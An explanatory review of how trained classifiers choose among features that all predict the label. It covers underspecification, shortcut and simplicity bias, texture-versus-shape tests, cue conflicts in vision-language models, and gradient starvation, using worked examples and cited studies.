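# How Learned Models Choose Among Features That All Predict the Label, and How This Is Tested

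## Why can training data leave the intended concept undecided?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, into categories. In supervised learning, a designer collects examples, labels each one, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The designer knows what the labels stand for, but the program receives only the examples and their labels. In many datasets, several properties of the examples predict the labels equally well, so a trained model can match every label while relying on a property the designer never had in mind. Researchers have studied this problem under several names. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias. In one of its examples, image networks meant to recognise pneumonia in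 chest X-rays relied on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals and learned little about the disease.

### Smiling faces and the word HAPPY

Suppose a designer wants a classifier that tells smiling people from unsmiling ones. The training set holds 1,000 photographs. In 500 of them a person smiles and the word HAPPY runs across the picture, and these carry the label 1. In the other 500 the person does not smile, the word is SAD, and the label is 0. (The HappyFaces benchmark consists of pictures like these.)

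One classifier, the text reader, outputs 1 whenever the word is HAPPY, regardless of the face, and another, the expression reader, outputs 1 whenever the person smiles, regardless of the word. The training set covers two of the four possible combinations of expression and text.

| | Word HAPPY | Word SAD |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling face | In training (500 pictures, label 1). Text reader: 1. Expression reader: 1. | Not in training. Text reader: 0. Expression reader: 1. |
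| Unsmiling face | Not in training. Text reader: 1. Expression reader: 0. | In training (500 pictures, label 0). Text reader: 0. Expression reader: 0. |

Both classifiers label all 1,000 training pictures correctly, a score of 100%. In the two remaining cells they disagree on every single picture.

A *feature*, or cue, is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The *intended concept*, here the expression, is the feature the designer wants the model to use. A *spurious feature*, here the word, predicts the label in training but is not the intended concept. A *conflict case* is an input whose intended and spurious features indicate different labels, such as a smiling face marked SAD. The *source data* are the labelled examples on which the designer trains the model, and the *target data* are the inputs it must handle afterwards, which can include conflict cases.

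The correlation between expression and text is *complete* in this training set, because the two agree on every example. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define this condition formally in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The correlation coefficient between the two concepts equals 1 on the source data and is below 1 on the target data. They also define the *mix rate*, the share of target data on which the concepts disagree. If the target data hold 100 pictures from each cell of the grid, the mix rate is 50%, the expression reader gets all 400 right and the text reader gets 200. A classifier that follows the wrong one of two features scores one minus the mix rate, so at a mix rate of 1% it scores 99% even though it fails on every example where the features disagree. The definition also covers more than two concepts. With three (say expression, word and the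 colour of the letters), there are six patterns in which at least one concept differs from the others, and the mix rate is the total share of all six.

An *incomplete* correlation is easier to deal with because some training examples break it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 training pictures are conflict cases whose labels follow the expression. The expression reader still scores 100%, but the text reader drops to 95%, so the training data now give a reason to prefer the expression reader. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats the share of such examples, here 5%, as a basic quantity of the learning problem, because a learner can use them to avoid the spurious feature. Daniels and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly concerned incomplete correlations and relied on giving the exceptional examples more weight. This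 method can't be used when the correlation is complete, because there are no exceptional examples.

### The set of functions that fit

A classifier that responds only to expression and text outputs 0 or 1 for each of the four cells, so sixteen such classifiers are possible. Training fixes the outputs in two cells, which leaves four classifiers: the text reader, the expression reader, one that outputs 1 only if the face smiles *and* the word is HAPPY, and one that outputs 1 if *either* holds. A real network can also respond to lighting, hair or the position of the letters, and then too many classifiers fit the training data to list.

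Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the family a precise definition. Let F be the set of all functions the model could represent, and let L(f) be the expected error of a function f on the source distribution, the process from which the source data come. The near-optimal set at level ε is then

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }.

The set contains every function whose source error is at most ε, for some small ε. If the correlation is incomplete, with conflict cases making up 5% of the source distribution, the text reader has an error of 0.05, so it belongs to the set at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.01. Conflict cases therefore help only if the learner gets its error below the proportion of conflict cases in the source distribution.

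Testing on held-out data, which the designer draws from the same source as the training data but keeps out of training, cannot separate the functions in the near-optimal set. Wherever two functions give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. So if each is wrong on at most a share ε of source inputs, the two can differ on at most 2ε of them, which is 2% for ε = 0.01. Under complete correlation, the text reader and the expression reader don't differ on any source inputs, and both would still be perfect on a held-out set of a million pictures.

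Unlabelled target data help a little more. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent if they give the same answers on every picture in an unlabelled target set, which reduces an unmanageable space of functions to a finite list of possible sets of answers. The list shows where the candidates differ, but not which one the designer meant.

### Underspecification in practice

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They define a training pipeline (the model, the data and the held-out test together) as underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on the source distribution. This causes problems when those predictors behave differently on other distributions.

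D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which the disease spreads, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the epidemic, and the second implies less than 5%. In their own example, D'Amour and colleagues show two fitted pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returned a different pair depending on its starting value of D.

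D'Amour and colleagues found this behaviour in a large image network, ResNet-50. They trained it fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The fifty copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was at best weakly related to its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

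The pixelation result doesn't show which cues each copy used, because pixelation is not a rival feature in the way the word HAPPY is. In a more direct test, D'Amour and colleagues trained five versions of the language model BERT from scratch, then trained each version further in twenty separate runs to judge how similar two sentences are. The models agreed with human similarity scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, so models that scored about equally well on the ordinary test relied on gender to quite different degrees.

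Many genetic variants naturally occur together so regularly that a risk score can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection from these near-duplicates. All performed similarly on British test data. Their performance varied far more on data from people outside that group, and it was only weakly related to their British results (a rank correlation of 0.135).

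The paper distinguishes these failures from another kind, which it calls structural. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer came to rely on the ink. Since the ink may reflect information that is not visible in the photograph, the most accurate possible predictor on the source data would have to use it. The data in this case favour the wrong feature, whereas in the smile and text example they favour neither.

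If copies of a model retrained with new seeds behave differently, the data left something open. If they all behave alike, the data may have settled the matter, or the copies may all have the same leaning. For example, fifty copies that all read the text would not show that the training pictures ruled out other concepts. Lee and colleagues make this point about ensembles, groups of separately trained models, whose members tend to share a preference for simple functions.

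### What settles the choice instead

Training returns one function, so when several fit the data equally well, something other than the data must select among them. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these functions over another is called *inductive bias*. It can come from the network's architecture, the training procedure, or the initial weights. Ye and colleagues connect it with the "no free lunch" theorem, which they interpret as showing that no single model is best on all problems. A learner without any inductive bias would have no basis for answering on an unfamiliar input, so the practical issue is which bias it has.

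Even a model with only two adjustable weights, a and b, can fit the training data in more than one way. Let s be 1 for a smile and −1 for no smile, and let t be 1 for HAPPY and −1 for SAD. The classifier computes the score a·s + b·t and outputs 1 if the score is positive. In every training picture s equals t, so the score is (a + b)·s and the data constrain only the sum of the weights. On a smiling face marked SAD, however, the score is a − b. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because s and t are identical throughout the training set, it shifts a and b by the same amount at every step, so a − b keeps its initial value. The trained classifier therefore follows the expression if a started out larger and the text if b did, even though the training data and training accuracy are the same in both cases.

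In this toy model, the outcome depends on an arbitrary starting point. Large networks also have systematic preferences, often for the simpler feature. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* (2026) gives an example that uses the same grid with text. A language model learned to separate Spanish code from English prose, and when it then had to classify Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

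Philosophers met the problem earlier, as a puzzle about induction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Nelson Goodman discussed an invented predicate, "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two imply different colours for the first emerald examined after t. The form of the predicates gives no reason to prefer "green". The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so would the definition of "green" for a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green). Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green"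 because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. This explains the preference by a human inductive bias rather than by the evidence about emeralds.

### Spurious for whom?

Whether the word HAPPY or the smile is the spurious feature depends on what the designer wants. If the designer wanted software that extracts text from images, the photographs, labels and trained model could all stay the same, but the text reader would now be the correct classifier, the smile would be spurious, and the two classifiers' scores on the balanced target set would swap. The same holds outside toy examples. Lee and colleagues mention a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest as treatment. The drain is spurious for a hospital that wants to find untreated patients, but it is the intended concept for an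 audit of who has received treatment.

The common definitions of "spurious" mostly support this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) counts a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, which presupposes that somebody has already named the concept. Ye and colleagues explain the word by the tendency of such correlations to change when real-world data shift. Whether a correlation changes also depends on what the labels record. In the grid, the conflict cases have no labels until somebody decides this, and the decision determines whether the word or the smile stops predicting them. *Agree to Disagree*, a paper on training models that differ from one another, notes that training data alone do not always show whether a feature is spurious or will transfer to new data.

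Some language researchers use the term "spurious" more broadly. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) examines a proposal by Gardner and colleagues, who argue that because meaning in language comes from combining parts, every correlation between a label and a single input feature is spurious. By this definition, a feature can be spurious regardless of what the designer wanted.

If the designer's purpose makes a feature spurious, the missing information has to come from outside the source data, though very little may be needed. Lee and colleagues imagine a training set of cows on grass and camels on sand, where one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to distinguish a classifier that uses the animal from one that uses the background. Similarly, one labelled picture of a smiling face marked SAD can distinguish a classifier that reads the expression from one that reads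 the text. If the label is 1, it rules out the text classifier, but not a classifier that outputs 1 for *either* a smile or the word HAPPY. Ruling that one out takes a second label, for an unsmiling face marked HAPPY.

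## When several visual features predict the label equally well, which one does a network use?

Researchers study this by training networks on images in which several features are completely correlated, then testing them on images in which those features indicate different labels. On simple synthetic images, networks mostly rely on one feature, usually the same one across training runs. The evidence from photographs is more mixed. The best-known result, that image networks rely more on texture than on shape, now seems to be partly a product of how researchers tested it.

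### A card-sorting test for networks

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures whether a person sorting cards by one rule can switch to another. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a version for neural networks, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML). Each image varies in K features, and each feature has L numbered values. For colour, 1 might mean red and 2 green; for shape, 1 might mean square and 2 ellipse. The training set contains only images whose features all have the same number, and that number is the label, so red squares get label 1 and green ellipses get label 2. The features are therefore perfectly correlated, and each one alone predicts the label. In a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns, the training images fill the diagonal.

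The test images come from every cell of the table in equal proportions. For each feature k, Scimeca and colleagues compute the *unbiased accuracy* of a model f:

acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) · Σ Pr[ f(X) = i_k ]

The sum runs over all L^K cells, X is a random image from the cell, and i_k is the value of feature k in that cell. acc_k is the accuracy the model would have if feature k were the intended concept.

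If each feature has L values, a model that always follows feature k scores 100% on k and 1/L on every other feature. Its answer is right for another feature m only in cells where k and m have the same value, and for each value of k, only one of the L values of m matches. With four features of three values each, there are 81 cells, and k and m match in 27 of them. A model that ignores shape and always follows colour therefore scores 33.3% on shape. No model can score 100% on two features at once, because their values differ in the remaining cells.

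Scimeca and colleagues first used DSprites, a set of small images of simple shapes on a black background, and added colour to them. Colour, scale, shape and orientation each had three values, and all four predicted the label. They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20, which applies the same filters across the whole image) and a vision transformer (ViT, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another). All three relied far more on colour than on any other feature, with an unbiased accuracy near 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on the other three features, which is the score expected from a network that uses only colour. ResNet20 also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers varied colour at random, so that it no longer predicted the label, scale took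 its place and the order of the remaining features did not change.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the runs ten times with different initial weights, and the ranking hardly varied. In the two-weight classifier described earlier, the initial weights alone determined the choice between expression and text. Here, the networks shared a preference that had more influence than their initial weights. The researchers attribute this preference to the relative simplicity of the features.

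The same test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, gave a weaker pattern. With two values per feature, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of the three features explained the networks' 100% accuracy on diagonal images. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, but a mixture of the labelled features could produce similar results. A model that took a majority vote of the three would classify every diagonal image correctly and score 75% on each feature, because the vote disagrees with each feature in only two of the eight cells. The researchers also connect the preference for ethnicity with skin colour, by analogy with the DSprites result, but the test did not separate skin colour from other facial differences.

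### What remains of the losing feature

A network whose answers follow colour might still represent shape internally. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested for this with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. Their Trifeature dataset has 100,000 images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In one training set, shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly and texture was irrelevant. In another, shape and texture predicted it and colour was irrelevant. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, froze the weights, and measured how accurately a linear probe could recover each feature from the upper layers.

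The probes always recovered one of the two predictive features much better than the other. They recovered colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, they recovered the less recoverable feature even less accurately than they did from an untrained network, so training had removed information about a feature that predicted every label. The order was the same before training, when colour was already the easiest to recover and texture the hardest.

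Hermann and Lampinen also tested cases in which one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it only some of the time. The trained network generally represented the second feature no better than an untrained one did, and often worse, unless the two features matched in at least about 90% of images.

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network's output may not depend on it. In a separate experiment without images, Hermann and Lampinen tested which features the output depended on. The inputs were 32-bit strings containing an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could extract, and a hard one, which depended on whether two bits differed. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. It switched to the hard feature when the easy one predicted poorly.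 The title of a 2024 follow-up, which used simpler shapes and textures, states its finding: *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*.

### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a starker result with a dataset they call MNIST-CIFAR. Each of its 50,000 training images has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class always have a 0 above a car, and images in the other always have a 1 above a truck.

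To see which half of the image a network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a random image, which made that half independent of the label. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the network ranks all images of one class above all images of the other and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, scored 1.00 when the photographs were random and between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were random. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave nearly the same results. Randomizing the photographs also left the distribution of the networks' raw output scores essentially unchanged, so the networks were no less confident when the photograph conflicted with the digit.

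The photographs were learnable, since one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. But the digits were in practice somewhat more accurate as well as easier to learn. Shah and colleagues separated ease from accuracy with synthetic data in which each example is a list of 50 numbers. One number separated the classes with a single threshold but allowed only 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 allowed 100%, but the classes alternated along its range, so a network needed several thresholds to use it. Fully connected networks reached about 95% test accuracy, which dropped to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple number. When the simple number was left out of the data, the same networks learned the others and reached 100%. Relying on the simple number therefore lowered their accuracy even on data from the training distribution.

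Later work has confirmed the digit result. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the network again relied mainly on the digits, even after longer training. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extended the dataset to ten classes to test a possible remedy. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond these two-part images, for example to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers chose partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, and the features in these datasets are easier to identify.

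### Texture against shape

The best-known study with photographs is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 conflict cases, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people. For four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

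Unlike WCST-ML, this experiment did not control how well texture and shape predict the label, and texture may simply be a very good predictor in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, and still has the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of cases, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original pictures, so the preference came at least partly from the data. Hermann and Lampinen's ResNet-50 also favoured shape over texture when both predicted the label perfectly, although their flat, computer-drawn objects differ greatly from photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are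 not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) likewise traced the bias mainly to training objectives and data augmentation, and less to architecture.

Burgert and colleagues dispute the measurement. Style transfer applies the new texture to the background as well as the object, so a conflict image contains much more texture evidence than shape evidence. The transferred texture also carries colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed category silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. Removing the texture around the object raised the shape scores of ordinary networks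 about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and weakened one feature at a time, instead of putting features in conflict. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows the accuracy of people and networks on the altered pictures as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals.

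| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but little more than a quarter when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also found large differences between fields. The networks they trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those they trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

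### Why the two tests can disagree

A conflict test measures which of two features wins when they disagree, and a suppression test measures how much accuracy a network loses when one feature is missing. The two tests can give very different results for the same network. For example, suppose a classifier predicts the class from the sign of s + 2t, where s is 1 or −1 depending on which class the shape indicates, and t is the same for texture. When shape and texture conflict, texture wins every time, so the classifier has a texture bias of 100%. But if either feature is missing, its value is 0 and the classifier follows the other with no loss of accuracy, so a suppression test would show that the classifier depends on neither feature.

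Burgert and colleagues have therefore not shown that a standard ResNet-50 would classify the cat with elephant skin as a cat. The conflict test is more direct for a designer worried about inputs with conflicting cues, provided both cues are clearly visible. Suppression is more informative about inputs that lack a feature, such as a blurred photograph.

Shah and colleagues' test is also a conflict test, because a random digit contradicts the photograph about half the time. In the s + 2t classifier, randomising the shape would not change any answer, but it would reduce the size of the score from 3 to 1 wherever shape and texture disagreed. Randomising the photographs produced no such change in the networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR, which is good evidence that they ignored the photographs altogether rather than just giving them less weight.

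Suppression methods can also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that their smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape signal. Some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% may reflect this difference. Comparisons between networks are safer, because every network received the same pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce a feature without fully removing it, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges that could confuse a network.

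Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise a further objection to the original score. It is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score therefore doesn't show how little networks recognise in the style-transfer images. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all the ImageNet labels, the top answer matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%.

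Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture isolates its cue as far as possible. The researchers take the rank r of the correct label in a network's full list of guesses and average 1/r over the pictures, once for shape and once for texture. The texture preference is the texture average divided by the sum of both averages. For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 it is 0.49, close to even, while the older images give 0.77. Larger models with broader training (OpenCLIP and DINOv2) prefer shape.

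This casts doubt on a strong texture bias as a general description of ResNet-50, but it does not show which cue wins when the two conflict. The s + 2t classifier would recognise both pure cues perfectly and score 0.5, although it gives texture more weight. The result also depends on whether the ten shape categories are as hard to recognise as the ten texture categories. Kim and colleagues tried to ensure this by checking how well people and networks recognised them.

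### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) gave them texture-shape conflicts and found that the wording of the question could shift which cue they preferred. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested current models and people on a much broader set of conflicts. For example, they placed photographs of different objects side by side in one image, partly covered one object with another, or wrote the name of a different object across the picture. The model then chose which of 16 options best described the image.

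Some of the conflicts are between components of a photograph. Low frequencies carry its coarse light and dark areas, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A photograph can also be split into amplitude, which is the strength of each wave pattern in the image, and phase, which is where the patterns line up. The table shows the percentage of times people and three of the models chose the first cue in each pair when asked a neutral question.

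| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or written word | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |
| Left or right | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Top or bottom | 50.5 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 62.3 |
| Foreground or background | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Low or high frequencies | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Phase or amplitude | 97.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

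In a seventh conflict, the researchers put three photographs into the red, green and blue channels of one image. All the models they tested favoured the green channel, then red, then blue, as people did. All the models also favoured phase over amplitude and, by a small margin, foreground over background. On the other conflicts, the models had no common order of preference like the one Scimeca and colleagues found on DSprites.

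The two findings are compatible because only one of the experiments controlled the training data. Scimeca and colleagues trained each network from scratch on data in which every feature was equally predictive. Gavrikov and colleagues tested finished models, whose training data may have favoured some cues over others. These tests show which cue a given model follows when cues conflict, but they can't separate the learner's inductive bias from the influence of its data.

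The models differed most when an object conflicted with a written word, which is the conflict closest to the smiling face marked SAD. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers that followed the object ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. A designer who wants to know whether a model will follow the face or the word has to test that particular model, since even a model of a different size from the same family may do the opposite.

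## Why do networks prefer some features to others?

Networks with very different architectures all preferred colour on the DSprites images, although scale, shape and orientation predicted the label equally well. Most explanations of such preferences start from differences either in how much the features change the input or in how complicated a function the network needs to extract them.

### Larger features win in a linear classifier

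The simplest explanation is size. Let m be the average input. Suppose that the first feature shifts the input by a/2 or −a/2, and the second shifts it by b/2 or −b/2, where a and b are vectors with one entry per pixel. If the correlation is complete, the training data contain only two kinds of input:

label 1: x = m + (a + b)/2

label 0: x = m − (a + b)/2

A linear classifier computes the score w · (x − m), where w is a vector of weights, and outputs 1 if the score is positive. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of (a + b) to w, because every training input differs from m by plus or minus half of a + b. Starting from zero, w therefore always remains a multiple of a + b. In a conflict case where the first feature indicates label 1 and the second indicates label 0, the input is m + (a − b)/2. With w = a + b, its score is

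(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2.

The terms containing a · b cancel, so this holds even if the two features overlap in the input. The score is positive whenever a is longer than b, which means the classifier follows the larger feature.

For example, let a and b be perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1. A training input with label 1 scores (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the conflict case scores (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so the classifier is almost as confident on the conflict case as on its training data. The feature a is three times as long as b but contributes nine times as much to the score, because training also gives it three times the weight. In the earlier two-weight classifier, expression and text had the same size, so the difference between their squared lengths was zero and the initial weights decided the outcome.

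A visual feature's size, measured as the length of its vector, depends partly on how many pixels it covers. If every affected pixel changes by the same amount, the vector for a word covering 900 pixels is three times as long as the vector for a mouth covering 100. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), colour accounted for 25.43% of the pixel variation in handwritten digits coloured red or green. According to the paper, networks pick up such high-variance features early in training.

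The derivation also works for a linear probe on a language model's activations, and *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* presents it for that case. There, the size of a feature in the activations predicted well which feature a probe followed. It predicted the behavior of fine-tuned models much less well, so size in this simple sense can't be the whole explanation for nonlinear networks.

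### Availability can outweigh predictivity

In most datasets, some features predict the label better than others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated artificial data in which they could vary the two separately.

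For each example, the researchers chose a label y of 1 or −1, then drew one number for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. Each number came from a normal distribution with mean μ·y and standard deviation 1, so its sign usually matched the label. Predictivity is the probability of a match, which is 0.9 when μ is 1.28 and 0.85 when μ is 1.04. To make an input of 100 numbers, they multiplied each feature by a random direction and an amplification factor α, then added the two results. Raising α makes a feature more available without making it more predictive, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. They could also make a feature harder to extract by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

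Since both features are noisy, even the best possible classifier uses both. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared a model's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best classifier. They tested the model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, calculated how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature, and subtracted the same quantity for the best classifier. The resulting bias lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that the model relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does.

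When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias increased with depth in tests where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.9 for the core feature, but was amplified 64 times as much. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced a clear bias.

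The result for linear models doesn't contradict the derivation above, because it comes from different data. In these noisy data, the two features often disagree, so a linear model can improve its fit by giving an amplified feature a proportionally smaller weight. When the features are completely correlated, this correction doesn't improve the fit on any training example. Designers therefore can't assume that a linear model will be unaffected by a feature's size.

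Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. They varied availability by resizing the shapes. A ResNet-18 network preferred the larger shape when both were equally predictive, and also when the larger one was less predictive but four times as available. The researchers then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the bird is the core feature. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on conflict cases fell far more than it would for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved that accuracy. These results are good evidence that availability is a cause of the network's preference, because the researchers manipulated it directly.

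*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a similar preference in tasks that depend on texture. Networks often learned from a few low-frequency components, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

### Gradient starvation

Size can explain why a network learns one feature first. *Gradient starvation* is an explanation of why it often doesn't go on to learn the second feature as well.

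The usual loss for a two-class problem is log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin, the score in favour of the correct label. The size of its gradient with respect to M is 1/(1 + e^M), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.018 at a margin of 4, a 28-fold drop. This gradient depends only on the total margin, regardless of which features produced it. Once one feature gives an example a large margin, that example therefore contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

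In the linear example with lengths 3 and 1, the large feature supplies nine tenths of the margin throughout training. When the margin reaches 4, the large feature has contributed 3.6 and the small one 0.4. Without the large feature, the small one would have to supply all 4, and the classifier would learn the small feature given enough time.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to features of different strength. Let s₁ be the strength of the first feature and z₂ the network's response to the second at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

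dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening the first feature leaves the network with a weaker response to the second. The researchers proved that this happens when the first feature is stronger and the two are weakly coupled. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their weights.

They also showed the effect with points on a plane. The two classes formed interlocking curves, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

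If large margins cause starvation, preventing them should help the network learn the second feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. One test used coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy, the penalty raised this to 68.4%, and a network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. The penalised network still learned the colour, but colour affected its output less, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training set. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender where the network does worst, from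 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

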